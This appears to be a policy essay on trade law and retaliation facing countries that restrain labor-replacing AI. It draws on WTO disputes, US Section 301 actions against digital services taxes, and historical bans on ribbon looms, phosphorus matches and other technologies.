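If a country doesn't comply with a final WTO ruling, the winner can only retaliate. After the United States failed to comply in *US–Gambling*, Antigua claimed losses of $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators let it suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore. A large economy can therefore break these rules with few legal consequences if only small countries complain. A small economy has more reason to obey them, and its larger partners can punish it without going to the WTO.

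The rules still influence governments that want others to follow them. The EU, for instance, spent years designing its carbon charge to withstand a WTO challenge. Legal uncertainty also gives domestic opponents an argument against restraint. A ministry opposed to restraint can warn that it would violate a treaty, and nobody can prove otherwise until a panel has ruled.

### Keeping foreign access unchanged

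In *Domestic Policies, National Sovereignty, and International Economic Institutions* (2001), economists Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger made a case for giving governments more freedom over labor standards. In their model, one country's standards affect others only through trade, by changing how much foreigners can sell and at what price. Governments therefore don't need to negotiate over standards, and each can choose its own as long as it adjusts its tariffs to keep foreign access to its market unchanged.

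Suppose Home can import shirts for $3 and charges a tariff of $1, so shirts sell for $4. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 140 − 10*P* million shirts a year. Home's factories make 20(*P* − *c*) million, where *c* is the dollar cost a labor rule adds to each shirt. The table shows the effect of a rule that adds $1.50 a shirt.

| | Price | Shirts sold (millions) | Made in Home (millions) | Imported (millions) |
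|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labor rule, $1 tariff | $4 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Labor rule, $1 tariff | $4 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Labor rule, $2 tariff | $5 | 90 | 70 | 20 |

With the rule alone, Home's factories would lose 30 million sales, all to foreign competitors. If Home also raises its tariff to $2, foreign factories sell 20 million shirts at $3 each, the same as before the rule, so they have no grounds for complaint. Home's customers pay for the rule through higher prices. The same principle would require a country that weakened its labor standards to lower its tariffs.

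WTO members have promised not to raise tariffs above certain limits, so a country already at its limit couldn't make this adjustment without renegotiating. Bagwell and Staiger thought fairly modest rule changes would be enough and would give governments more control over domestic policy.

Their principle is harder to apply to AI because a restraint often keeps costs from falling instead of raising them. If Home forbids its shirt factories to automate, their costs stay where they were last year. Compared with last year, the ban hasn't given foreigners any extra access to Home's market, so Home can't raise its tariff, even if foreign factories now use AI and take most of the market. Home might instead compare its imports with what they would have been if its own factories had automated too. That comparison would justify a higher tariff, but it depends on a guess about how many factories would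 have automated and how much they would have saved. Foreign governments would have good reason to dispute the guess.

The principle also works best for goods, because countries rarely charge tariffs on services. To cover call centers, Home would need a new charge on imported services, and it would be difficult to measure the AI used in them.

### Safeguards for workers

Chen mainly proposes a special AI safeguard that would cover goods, services and combinations of the two. Actual or potential job losses would be enough to justify it, and a government could apply it to several industries at once. The government would not have to show that the surge in imports was unforeseen, which is now required for safeguards on goods. Developing countries that used the safeguard would not owe compensation. To separate worker protection from ordinary protectionism, Chen would require transparency, a time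 limit and a minimum level of job loss.

In *Towards a More Inclusive Globalization* (2019), the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik proposed letting countries restrict imports that undermine their labor standards, a problem he called "social dumping." A country could do so after a public investigation in which importers, consumers and other affected groups could testify. Low foreign wages would not justify restrictions if they merely reflected low productivity. Rodrik was mainly concerned with exploited workers, and a foreign company that uses AI may not be exploiting anyone. But his reasoning could extend to AI if voters had decided that companies should not replace call-center agents with machines, and imports let companies do so anyway.

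Both ideas could be used to disguise protectionism. AI will soon have some part in making almost every import, so any industry that is losing jobs could blame it. For example, a shoe manufacturer undercut by cheap foreign labor might point out that its competitor uses AI to design soles. Chen's version is easier to abuse because job losses alone would qualify. Rodrik's hearings would at least let the manufacturer's customers object, although companies that want protection usually have more at stake, and more money for lawyers, than shoppers do.

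WTO rules let a country restrict trade to conserve a natural resource only if it also limits its own production or consumption. Adding a similar condition for AI would let a country restrict imports made with AI only if it held its own companies to the same limit. Shoe manufacturers that wanted to automate would have to choose between using AI and being protected from imports. This could prevent some abuse, but not all, because an industry too far behind to use AI would lose nothing by giving it up.

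## Retaliation by trading partners

A trading partner that objects to a country's restraint on AI can put tariffs on that country's exports without waiting for a WTO ruling. The tariffs can cover goods unrelated to AI, and the partner can offer to lift them once the country drops the restraint. The government then has to weigh call center jobs, for example, against exports of wine or car parts.

### When a threat is believable

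Suppose Home sells Foreign 1 billion units of goods a year at $100 each, and Foreign threatens a tariff unless Home drops its restraint on AI. Foreign's customers buy 20 million fewer units for each dollar the price they pay rises, and Home's exporters supply 37.5 million fewer for each dollar less they receive per unit. The table compares a moderate tariff with a very high one.

| | 25 percent tariff | 100 percent tariff |
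|---|---|---|
| Price Home's exporters receive | $92 | $74 |
| Price Foreign's customers pay | $115 | $148 |
| Units sold | 700 million | 32 million |
| Effect on Home | −$6.8 billion | −$13.3 billion |
| Effect on Foreign, including tariff revenue | +$3.4 billion | −$22.6 billion |

With the 25 percent tariff, Home's exporters lose $8 on each of the 700 million units they still sell, or $5.6 billion. They also lose an average of $4 in profit on each of the 300 million units they no longer sell, or $1.2 billion. Foreign's customers lose about $12.7 billion, but its government collects $16.1 billion, so Foreign gains overall and Home should take the threat seriously. The 100 percent tariff almost ends the trade and costs Home twice as much. But Foreign collects little revenue from it and loses more than Home does, so Home can reasonably doubt that Foreign would keep it for long.

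Foreign gains from the moderate tariff only because it buys enough to make Home's exporters cut their prices. If Foreign were small, those exporters would sell elsewhere and Foreign's own customers would pay the tariff, which is one reason the United States could ignore Antigua. If Home is large, it can wipe out Foreign's gain by putting tariffs on Foreign's goods in return.

The expected loss from retaliation adds to the income Home already gives up through restraint. If the restraint is worth $3 billion a year to Home before counting retaliation, and the 25 percent tariff would cost it $6.8 billion, Home should yield if it thinks the chance of the tariff is above 44 percent. This assumes yielding would prevent the tariff.

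A government may also carry out a threat at a loss to itself to discourage other countries from following the target's example. In December 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) threatened fees or restrictions on EU services over the EU's rules for technology companies, and said it would respond similarly to other countries that followed the EU's approach (MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). For the Philippines, such fees would fall on the same industry that a restraint might be meant to protect.

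### Why AI importers are more exposed

If the EU taxes or restricts American AI, American companies lose sales and their government has a grievance. But most of the companies that lose sales are American when the United States restrains AI at home. Foreign AI developers lose some customers too, but foreign call centers may gain work, so other governments have little reason to retaliate. They would have more reason if the United States also taxed or blocked imports that undercut its restraint. The HIRE Act's tax on payments for foreign services, for example, would hurt India and the Philippines, although neither buys enough from the United States to do it much harm by retaliating.

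A tax can fall mainly on American companies without naming them. Digital services taxes, which apply to the local revenue of large online firms, are the closest test so far of how the United States might respond to a tax on AI. France's 3 percent tax applies only to companies with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and €25 million in France. It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft but few French companies other than the advertising firm Criteo, according to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*. A token tax that exempted small AI providers could also fall mainly on American companies.

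A human-staffing rule is less obviously aimed at American companies than a digital tax, because it regulates employers, but it could cost those companies more. If European businesses spent $10 billion a year on American AI, a 3 percent tax would take $300 million. A staffing rule that prevented a tenth of those purchases would cost American companies $1 billion in sales, though not all of that would be profit. The United States may therefore react more strongly to a rule that protected many jobs than it did to digital taxes.

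### Section 301 and the first digital tax cases

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unfair to US commerce. A practice can be "unreasonable" without breaking any international agreement, so a restraint on AI that complies with WTO rules could still lead to tariffs. The US Trade Representative generally has to publish a notice, take comments and reach a finding before acting. TrendForce (2026), a market research company, notes that the tariffs don't have to fall on the industry in dispute. The trade consultant Yan Guangpu says exporters unconnected to technology may suffer most (Feng, 2026, in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*).

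The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR) opened its first digital tax case in July 2019, against France. In USTR's announcement, Robert Lighthizer, then the trade representative, said the tax "unfairly targets American companies." A year later, USTR announced a 25 percent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, but delayed collecting it and then suspended it in January 2021.

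USTR had meanwhile opened cases against ten other governments. It dropped four in March 2021. In June, it announced tariffs on goods from the remaining six (Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom) but suspended them at once. It terminated all seven actions that November without ever having collected any of the tariffs.

In October 2021, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom agreed to withdraw their digital services taxes once a global deal known as Pillar One took effect, and the United States agreed to drop its tariff threats. Pillar One would let countries tax some of the profits of the largest multinationals where their customers are. It has never taken effect, and the agreement has lapsed, according to the Tax Foundation.

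The five countries kept their taxes. Combined revenue from the taxes rose from $1.6 billion in 2021 to $3.6 billion in 2025, according to CCIA's *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026). CCIA, a technology industry association that opposes the taxes, compiled the data mostly from official figures.

### Who yielded

Trump called off trade talks with Canada on Friday, June 27, 2025. Canada dropped its digital services tax late that Sunday, the day before the first payments were due, and the two governments agreed to resume talks and aim for a deal by July 21 (The Western Producer's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance stalled trade talks with U.S* (2025)). Canada's government said it was acting "in anticipation of a mutually beneficial comprehensive trade arrangement" (Department of Finance Canada's *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*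 (2025)).

A year later, in mid-June 2026, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France repealed its digital services tax, Feng reports. On June 26, he extended the threat to all goods from any country that imposed such a tax, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals (South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026)). His post mentioned European countries that were "close to actually doing this," according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. Poland, for instance, had drafted a tax of up to 3 percent in January.

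Trump promised to act immediately, but the Supreme Court had struck down his broader tariffs in February, and Section 301 generally requires an investigation first. In July, CCIA still listed the five European taxes as in effect.

| Country | Tax | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3 percent | Dropped it hours before the first payments were due |
| India | 6 percent on online advertising, 2 percent on online sales | Abolished both in 2024 and 2025 |
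| Turkey | 7.5 percent | Cut it to 5 percent in 2026, with a further cut to 2.5 percent due in 2027 |
| France | 3 percent | Kept it, but did not adopt a proposed increase to 6 percent |
| United Kingdom | 2 percent | Kept it |
| Italy | 3 percent | Kept it and extended it to companies with less revenue in Italy |
| Spain | 3 percent | Kept it |
| Austria | 5 percent | Kept it |

Dependence on the American market explains Canada's response better than the other countries' responses. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with about a fifth or less for every other country in the table. But India and Turkey yielded at least partly despite depending far less on that market, and the United Kingdom kept its tax without the EU's protection. Turkey may also have had domestic reasons for its cuts. In France, the National Assembly rejected the whole finance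 bill that contained the tax increase, so the vote doesn't show that American threats prevented the increase.

Timing probably mattered too. Canada gave up money it had not yet collected, whereas the five European countries would have had to replace revenue already in their budgets. France, Italy, Spain and Austria also share a trade policy with the rest of the EU, which can respond to American tariffs with its own. Eight cases are too few to separate these explanations.

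Yielding didn't protect Canada for long. The two governments missed their July deadline, and on August 1, 2025, the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25 to 35 percent. A country that expects new tariffs whatever it does has less reason to give up a restraint.

### What France stands to gain and lose

France's tax raised about $875 million in 2025, according to the official estimate CCIA cites. France sells the United States roughly $60 billion of goods a year. The table assumes that French exporters, like Home's in the example above, lose 6.8 cents per dollar of sales with a 25 percent tariff and 13.3 cents with a 100 percent tariff. The figure for wine is illustrative.

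| Tariff | Exports covered | Exporters' loss | Tax revenue minus the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent on the goods USTR chose in 2020 | $1.3 billion | $88 million | +$787 million |
| 100 percent on wine | $3 billion | $400 million | +$475 million |
| 25 percent on all goods | $60 billion | $4.1 billion | −$3.2 billion |
| 100 percent on all goods | $60 billion | $8 billion | −$7.1 billion |

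France would break even if a 25 percent tariff covered about $13 billion of its exports. It could therefore afford the kind of retaliation the United States planned in 2020, but not a tariff on everything it sells there. If the tariff fell on wine, the treasury would collect more from the tax than winemakers lost, but the winemakers would still want the tax repealed unless the government compensated them.

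These sums count all the revenue as a gain for France, which is right only if American companies bear the tax. They might, according to EconoFact, because serving one more country costs Facebook almost nothing, so the advertising price that earned it the most before a small tax on revenue will still do so afterward. But the economist Jane Gravelle of the Congressional Research Service expects companies to pass such taxes on to advertisers, who may pass them on to their own customers. If French advertisers bear the tax, it mostly moves money from French businesses to the French government, and France as a whole gains little to offset the exporters' losses. The evidence doesn't yet settle who bears it.

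### The threat to the EU's digital rules

The United States also threatens tariffs over regulation, which resembles a limit on AI use more than a tax does. On July 23, 2026, the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for the largest online platforms. The European Commission objected to how Google ranked search results and how it restricted app developers from steering users to offers elsewhere (Campbell (2026), in *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*). The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation, citing fines on Google, Apple and other companies (Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). American lawmakers had been asking for one (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

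Trump's announcement did not itself open a case. TrendForce reported that, as of July 27, public information still consisted mainly of the announcement and official criticism of the EU. USTR proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods in November, with comments due by January 5, 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)). But that proposal came from a separate investigation into subsidized factory production, which covered 16 economies (Stan (2026), in *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*).

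A formal case could take about a year. The U.S. Trade Representative opened one against Brazil in July 2025, partly over digital trade, and announced action in July 2026.

The threat can be useful to the United States even if it never leads to a tariff. In April 2026, U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from the EU, South Korea and Australia while his office was investigating all three (The Korea Times, 2026). According to ITIF, he also said the Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the United States "really for the first time ever." ITIF has set out the case for a Section 301 investigation if the talks fail. In October, the United States renewed a warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless the EU enforced the act more gently, according to a Politico report quoted in a social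 media post by Penfrat (2026).

Restrictions on labor-replacing AI could face the same pressure, and the EU's AI companies could become targets. USTR has already named the French developer Mistral AI among the European firms that benefit from access to the American market (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*).

### The beef ban that survived sanctions

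The EU has kept its ban on growth hormones in cattle through decades of American pressure. It adopted the ban in the 1980s and applied it to imported meat from 1989. The United States responded that year with Section 301 tariffs on roughly $100 million of European goods, which it lifted in 1996 as the dispute moved to the WTO. In 1998, the WTO's appeals judges ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on an adequate assessment of the health risk.

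The EU kept the ban anyway. In July 1999, WTO arbitrators authorized the United States to impose sanctions on trade worth $116.8 million a year, and Canada on trade worth C$11.3 million. The United States then imposed 100 percent tariffs on products such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. The EU revised its rules in 2003 and claimed they now complied, but the sanctions continued.

The two sides eventually settled. In 2009, the EU agreed to allow a duty-free quota of beef from untreated cattle, and the United States lifted the last of its sanctions in 2011. Canada made a similar deal. Neither deal required the EU to accept hormone-treated beef.

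The EU could bear the American sanctions partly because the arbitrators limited them to the value of the lost beef trade. They covered less than 0.1 percent of EU exports to the United States. They hurt the listed producers badly, but those producers didn't necessarily blame the EU. In August 1999, for example, José Bové, a French farmer whose sheep's milk went into Roquefort, led protesters who dismantled a half-built McDonald's.

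The ban also had strong support at home. Consumers worried about food safety after the mad cow crisis, and European farmers had no competitive reason to seek repeal because imported beef had to meet the same standard. Exporters could certify that their cattle were untreated, and inspectors could test meat for residues. Shoppers paid somewhat more for beef.

A restraint on AI could have some of these advantages if voters cared strongly about the jobs and the restraint applied equally to imports. But officials can't test an imported service for AI as they test meat for hormones. AI is also an input to many industries, so banks, retailers and manufacturers might join exporters in asking for repeal. The sanctions could also be much larger than those over beef. If a restraint cost American AI companies $5 billion in sales, sanctions of the same value would be more than 40 times as large. Under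 Section 301, the United States could impose even larger sanctions without asking arbitrators to set a limit.

### American tariffs over forced labor

The United States treats labor conditions as grounds for trade measures. On July 24, 2026, it imposed tariffs of 10 to 12.5 percent on goods from 60 economies because, in its view, they had not done enough to keep out imports made with forced labor. Greer called this "both a human rights abuse and distortive trade practice" (Xinhua's *U.S. to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations* (2026)). A country that restrains AI could make a similar argument against imports made with AI that it forbids at home.

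The argument would be harder to win, since nearly every country forbids forced labor and few object to AI in principle. It is also unclear how much the American tariffs have to do with labor. They took effect just as a temporary 10 percent global tariff expired. The law firm alert *Opportunity to Comment on Foreign Trade Practices with New Tariffs Looming* (Townsend, Lo and colleagues, 2026) had said in March that USTR intended its new investigations to lead to replacement tariffs. Economies that already ban forced-labor imports, or have promised to, still face a 10 percent tariff. A country that sells $10 billion of covered goods would save at most $250 million a year by moving from the higher rate to that one.

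The United States also objects to some foreign laws on labor conditions. In August, it complained that the EU had not sufficiently weakened its supply-chain rules on human rights and environmental standards (Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026)). It would probably judge a limit on AI by its cost to American companies.

### Three choices for a country that imports AI

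A country that buys most of its AI from abroad can tax the foreign owners and accept the retaliation, encourage competition from open-weight models, or give in to the threat of it. Far more money may eventually be at stake than in today's digital taxes. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* puts the income of foreign AI owners at about an eighth of national output, or about a quarter if their share grows with automation. In the simulation, corporate, robot and token taxes mostly miss this income. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, like a digital services tax, can reach it, and so can a tax withheld from license fees before they go abroad.

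Such a tax recovers revenue but does little to keep people in their jobs. In the earlier example, a service costs 100 from a person and 10 from AI. Suppose 2 of the 10 is a foreign AI company's profit and the government takes 1 of it. Employers still pay 10 if the company can't profitably raise its price, or 11 if it passes the tax on, and they replace the worker either way. A tax high enough to protect the job would raise no revenue and would give the United States its strongest reason to retaliate.

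Workers can still benefit from the smaller tax if the government spends the money on them. France's $875 million would provide $8,750 a year for each of 100,000 displaced workers. That could pay for retraining but would not replace a salary.

Competition from open-weight models would keep more money in the country by reducing the foreign owner's profit. If it eliminated that profit, the service would cost 8 instead of 10. The United States would have little to complain about unless the country subsidized local models or kept American ones out. But cheaper AI gives employers slightly more reason to replace people, so this choice helps businesses and their customers more than the workers at risk.

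Yielding helps workers in export industries, such as French winemakers, if the United States keeps its side of the bargain. It doesn't help the people AI replaces, and the government gives up revenue it could have spent on them. A government that yields on taxes might still require notice of layoffs or limit dismissals. Those rules cost American AI companies few sales, largely because employers can still replace workers with AI.

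## Past restrictions on technology

Governments restricted useful technologies long before AI, sometimes for decades and despite foreign competition. The six cases in the table differ mainly in how freely the product crossed borders and how governments treated imports. Only the limits on ribbon looms and Indian cotton mills were meant mainly to protect jobs, but most of the others also left producers competing with rivals who did not have to follow the rule.

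| Restriction | Main reason | Was the product traded? | Import controls | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon looms in much of Europe | Weavers' jobs | Yes | Weak | 1620s to 1765, varying by place | Competition from places that allowed the loom |
| Firearms in Japan | Public order and class distinctions | Very little | Tight | 1588 to 1868, in changing forms | Foreign pressure and the fall of the shoguns |
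| New looms in Indian cotton mills | Jobs in hand weaving | Yes | Ban on foreign cloth | 1956 to 1985 | Failing mills and lost exports |
| White phosphorus in matches | Workers' health | Yes | Ban by all treaty members | From 1872 in Finland, from 1912 under a treaty | Still in force |
| Sow stalls in Britain | Animal welfare | Yes | None | From 1999 | Still in force |
| Growing genetically modified crops in the EU | Health and the environment | Yes | Imports allowed after approval | From the late 1990s | Still in force |

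### Ribbon looms and competition between cities

The ribbon loom let one weaver make several ribbons at once, and guild weavers feared for their work. The Dutch authorities restricted it in 1623, although some accounts date the first decree to 1632. Cologne banned it in 1676, and the Holy Roman emperor banned it throughout the empire in 1685 and again in 1719. According to a story printed in Venice in 1636, officials in Danzig had the loom's inventor killed, but the dates differ between versions and the story may be a legend.

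Basel was outside the emperor's control and allowed the loom, which arrived around 1670. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, local weavers reconstructed a design by Emanuel Hoffmann, a weaver from Haarlem. In other accounts, Hoffmann was a Basel merchant who smuggled a loom out of Haarlem. The loom gave Basel an advantage over its French competitors, and over the next century the city became Europe's leading producer of silk ribbon. By the 19th century the industry was the region's most important employer, according to the exhibition *Silk Ribbon. Capital, Art & Crisis*. Saxony openly allowed the loom in 1765.

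*Spatial competition, innovation and institutions* (Desmet, Greif and Parente, 2020) offers a general explanation for why such bans collapse. In its model, workers' organizations such as craft guilds can resist labor-saving machines, and whether a region industrializes depends on how much the guilds' cities compete with one another rather than on market size as such.

A simplified example shows why. Two cities each have 100 weavers, who each make one ribbon an hour. A new loom doubles each weaver's output and halves the price, and at the lower price customers buy 50 percent more ribbons in total. If the cities don't trade, a city that adopts the loom sells 150 ribbons an hour and needs only 75 weavers, so its guild has good reason to resist. If they trade, the number of weavers working in each city depends on what both cities do.

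| Which city uses the loom | Weavers at work in the first city | Weavers at work in the second city |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first | 150 | 0 |
| Both | 75 | 75 |

If only one city adopts the loom, it takes all the customers and needs more weavers than before, while the other city loses all its weaving jobs. Each guild therefore does better by accepting the loom, whatever the other does, even though the two cities together end up with 50 fewer jobs.

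If a machine multiplies output per worker by *a*, and the price falls in proportion, the number of jobs changes by a factor of *a*<sup>ε − 1</sup>. Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Jobs increase only if ε is above 1. Trade raises ε for a single city, whose lower price attracts customers from elsewhere, but not for all the cities combined.

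Desmet and colleagues support the theory with historical evidence on guilds and innovation. They also fit the model to data and find that it reproduces the timing of the Industrial Revolution and of the widening income gap between Europe and China. But England also had cheap coal and high wages, so matching the timing doesn't show that competition between cities was the cause. Historians disagree about guilds, too. S. R. Epstein argued that they helped spread skills and new techniques, while Sheilagh Ogilvie believes they mostly protected their members' incomes.

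The ribbon loom's history fits the direction of change the theory predicts better than the speed. Saxony's ban ended about 95 years after the loom reached Basel. Transport was slow, tolls were common, and the ban covered a large area, all of which weakened competition. Basel's success did little for the city's guild weavers, because merchants gave much of the work to families in the countryside.

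### Firearms in Japan

If competition ends restraint on a technology, a country without competitors should be able to maintain that restraint. The usual example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. Portuguese traders had brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the Japanese abandoned guns for more than 200 years after 1637. Kirkus Reviews called this "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock."

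Japanese historians reject Perrin's account, as Enomoto (2018) explains in *Giving Up the Gun?*. In 1588 the ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns. But another article of the order mentioned only swords, and officials mainly tried to limit who could carry swords, because these distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. In 1687, villagers in one domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the warriors had 200. In a group of mountain villages with 955 households, the number of guns rose from 436 in 1745 to 586 in 1836.

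The authorities were stricter about the use of guns against people. Domains registered guns, and villages decided who could be trusted with one. If villagers used guns in a dispute over land or water, the whole village could be punished. Lords and villagers mostly avoided shooting at each other during protests. Japan's strict modern gun laws date only from the Allied occupation after 1945.

Japanese gun design advanced slowly under the Tokugawa, but a long peace explains this at least as well as any restriction. The shoguns had defeated their domestic rivals, limited foreign contact and faced no serious foreign threat until American warships arrived in 1853. Japanese leaders then hurried to buy modern weapons. The case is therefore weak evidence that a country can give up a technology by choice. It does suggest that a government can control how people use a common technology when no outside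 rival gains from the limits.

### India's cotton mills

India tried to protect weavers from machines while trading with other countries. In 1956 the government banned mills from installing new looms except to replace old ones or to weave for export, according to Desai's *Technology and Market Structure Under Government Regulation*. It also taxed mill cloth more heavily than other cloth and subsidized hand weaving. A ban on imported cloth kept foreign mills from taking the market.

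Employment did grow. The CIA's *India's Cotton Textile Industry* (1971) estimated that mills' share of the country's cloth output fell from 73 percent in 1957 to 54 percent in 1970, and that small producers accounted for all the growth. Small producers employed about 6 million people, possibly twice as many as in the mid-1950s, and half of these workers were part-time. The mills employed about 900,000.

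These jobs had low productivity. If two part-time workers count as one full-time worker, small producers made about 800 meters of cloth per worker in 1970, compared with about 4,700 in the mills. The true gap was wider, because mill workers also spun the yarn that small producers used.

Many of the new jobs also did not go to the hand weavers the government wanted to help. The main beneficiaries were small workshops with powerlooms, which the limits on mills did not cover. Desai found that these workshops gained at the expense of hand weavers, and doubted that handlooms made more than 30 percent of small producers' cloth. Some powerloom owners spread their machines over several sites to avoid a tax on larger workshops, and many ran looms without a license. A restraint on AI that exempted small companies could similarly move work from large automated companies to small automated ones.

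India's share of world trade in cotton textiles fell from 11.3 percent in 1948–50 to 4.2 percent in 1968, according to the CIA. In August 1985, a speaker in the upper house of parliament put India's share of the textile market at "hardly 2 per cent" (Rajya Sabha (1985) debates). The 1948–50 figure makes the fall look worse than it was, because Japan's industry was still recovering from the war. India also had cotton shortages, restricted imports of machinery and synthetic fibers, and forced mills to sell some cheap cloth at controlled prices. The ban on new looms can't explain the whole decline, since it exempted looms used to make cloth for export.

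Still, the protected home market gave mills little reason to modernize. Fewer than 20 percent of India's looms were automatic, compared with 70 percent in Pakistan and 100 percent in Hong Kong. Similarly, the border charge in the earlier example could protect workers who served customers at home but not those who served customers abroad.

In 1985, a new policy in India removed the limits on textile mills' capacity. Critics in the lower house complained that it also freed the mills from their social obligations (Lok Sabha debates, 1985). Hand weavers kept some protection. According to Swarajya's *How China built 150 billion lead over India in textile exports*, mills had to supply half of their yarn in the loose coils that hand weavers use, until the government reduced the share to 40 percent in 2003. Kondo (2001), in a World Bank paper, argued that the costly support for handlooms was undesirable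 for both political and budgetary reasons.

### Sow stalls and genetically modified feed

Britain restricted how its farmers could keep pigs but left its pork market open. Parliament's 1991 legislation gave farmers until January 1, 1999, to stop keeping breeding sows in narrow stalls or on tethers, while farmers in other EU countries could continue. When a member of Parliament asked for a ban on pork from farms that still used the stalls, the minister replied that it would break Britain's EU and WTO obligations (Hansard, 1999).

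According to Pig World, British farmers had counted on retailers' assurances that they would require stall-free pork. Then the pound rose and Europe had a glut of pig meat, and retailers began importing cheaper meat from Denmark, the Netherlands and Germany. Some retailers required Danish suppliers to meet British standards, but too few did so to protect British farms.

Between 1998 and 2007, Britain's annual output of pig meat fell by 36 percent, from 1,155,000 tonnes to 739,000, according to the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *The English pig industry* (2009). The number of breeding sows fell by 40 percent, from about 780,000 to 470,000. In 1998 Britain produced 84 percent of the pig meat it ate, but a decade later it imported more than half.

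The committee called the ban a significant factor in driving farms out of business, but it is hard to say how significant. Pig prices collapsed in 1998, swine fever struck in 2000 and foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, and feed prices soared in 2007. Estimates of the ban's cost also varied widely. The government had expected it to cost £9 million in total, while the trade magazine Pig World estimated £323 million. The industry claimed that higher welfare standards added 6.4 pence per kilogram to costs, while the campaign group Compassion in World Farming estimated that giving up stalls added 2 pence.

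In 2006, a kilogram of pig meat cost 16.9 pence more to produce in Britain than in Denmark. Britain's welfare rules would explain 38 percent of that gap by the industry's estimate of their cost, and 12 percent by the campaigners' estimate. Even on the industry's figures, most of the gap had other causes, such as smaller litters. Sweden had stricter welfare rules than Britain in many areas but lower costs.

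The ban has lasted anyway, and the EU introduced a partial ban on stalls in 2013. British output recovered to 975,200 tonnes in 2025, from fewer sows, according to AHDB's *Another strong year for UK production* (2026). That is 32 percent above 2007 but still 16 percent below 1998. A restraint can therefore survive the loss of much of an industry, at least when voters care about its purpose and relatively few producers bear the cost. But for more than a decade, British shoppers bought meat from foreign sows kept in the type of stall Britain had banned.

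The EU has a similar arrangement for genetically modified crops. European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 each member country has been able to ban cultivation, and more than half have. Yet the EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year for animal feed, mostly from genetically modified plants.

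The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's slow approval of new crops, and a WTO panel ruled in their favor in 2006. The ruling covered the delays and did not require any country to grow the crops. Farmers have not forced a change either. Livestock producers can buy the imported feed, and Europe's crop growers lose fairly little because most don't grow soybeans. Livestock producers did object when slow approvals kept out some kinds of feed. In 2008 the chairman of the British Meat Processors Association asked a House of Commons committee why Britain could import meat from animals raised on such feed but not the feed itself.

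This restriction is easier to keep because imports are allowed, and it still keeps the crops out of most European fields, which was one of its aims. A call-center rule that let companies buy AI services abroad could last for the same reason, without saving the agents' jobs.

### Poisonous matches

Match factories faced the same problem of cheaper foreign production, but several governments solved it together. Matches made with white phosphorus were cheap and lit on any rough surface. The *Chronology of the global match industry* dates their development to 1832, though some other accounts put it a year or two earlier. The fumes caused phossy jaw, a painful and sometimes fatal disease that destroyed workers' jawbones. Doctors reported the first cases in 1845.

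By the 1850s manufacturers could make safer matches with red phosphorus, but these lit only on a specially treated surface. In 1898 French chemists introduced a match made with phosphorus sesquisulfide, which was much less poisonous and would light anywhere. After that, customers had little reason other than price to prefer the dangerous kind.

Governments first tried to make match-making safer. German-speaking states passed protective laws from 1846, according to Dicopolhis' *Match workers*. Finland banned white phosphorus in 1872 and Denmark in 1874, decades before any treaty. Switzerland banned it in 1879, but smuggling and secret production continued, and the government lifted the ban in 1882 before imposing a lasting one in 1898. France, where the state had a monopoly on matches and so had no private competitors to worry about, stopped using white phosphorus at about the same time.

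The Salvation Army opened a match factory in London in 1891 to show that a factory could do without white phosphorus. It used red phosphorus and paid about twice the usual wage. After ten years, Bryant and May, the country's best-known match company, bought it out. The high wages probably hurt the factory as much as the safer chemical did. Bryant and May had paid a fine in 1898 for failing to report cases of phossy jaw, the bone disease caused by white phosphorus, and in 1901 it announced that it would stop using the chemical.

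Other manufacturers feared that a ban would make them lose customers to foreign rivals. Governments took this concern seriously, and a draft treaty of 1905 would have taken effect only if every country at the conference joined, along with Japan, a major exporter of matches. On September 26, 1906, seven countries went ahead without waiting for the rest. Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland signed the Bern Convention, promising to ban the import and sale of white phosphorus matches as well as their manufacture. The convention took effect on January 1, 1912, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *International Convention for the Prohibition of the Use of White (Yellow) Phosphorous*.

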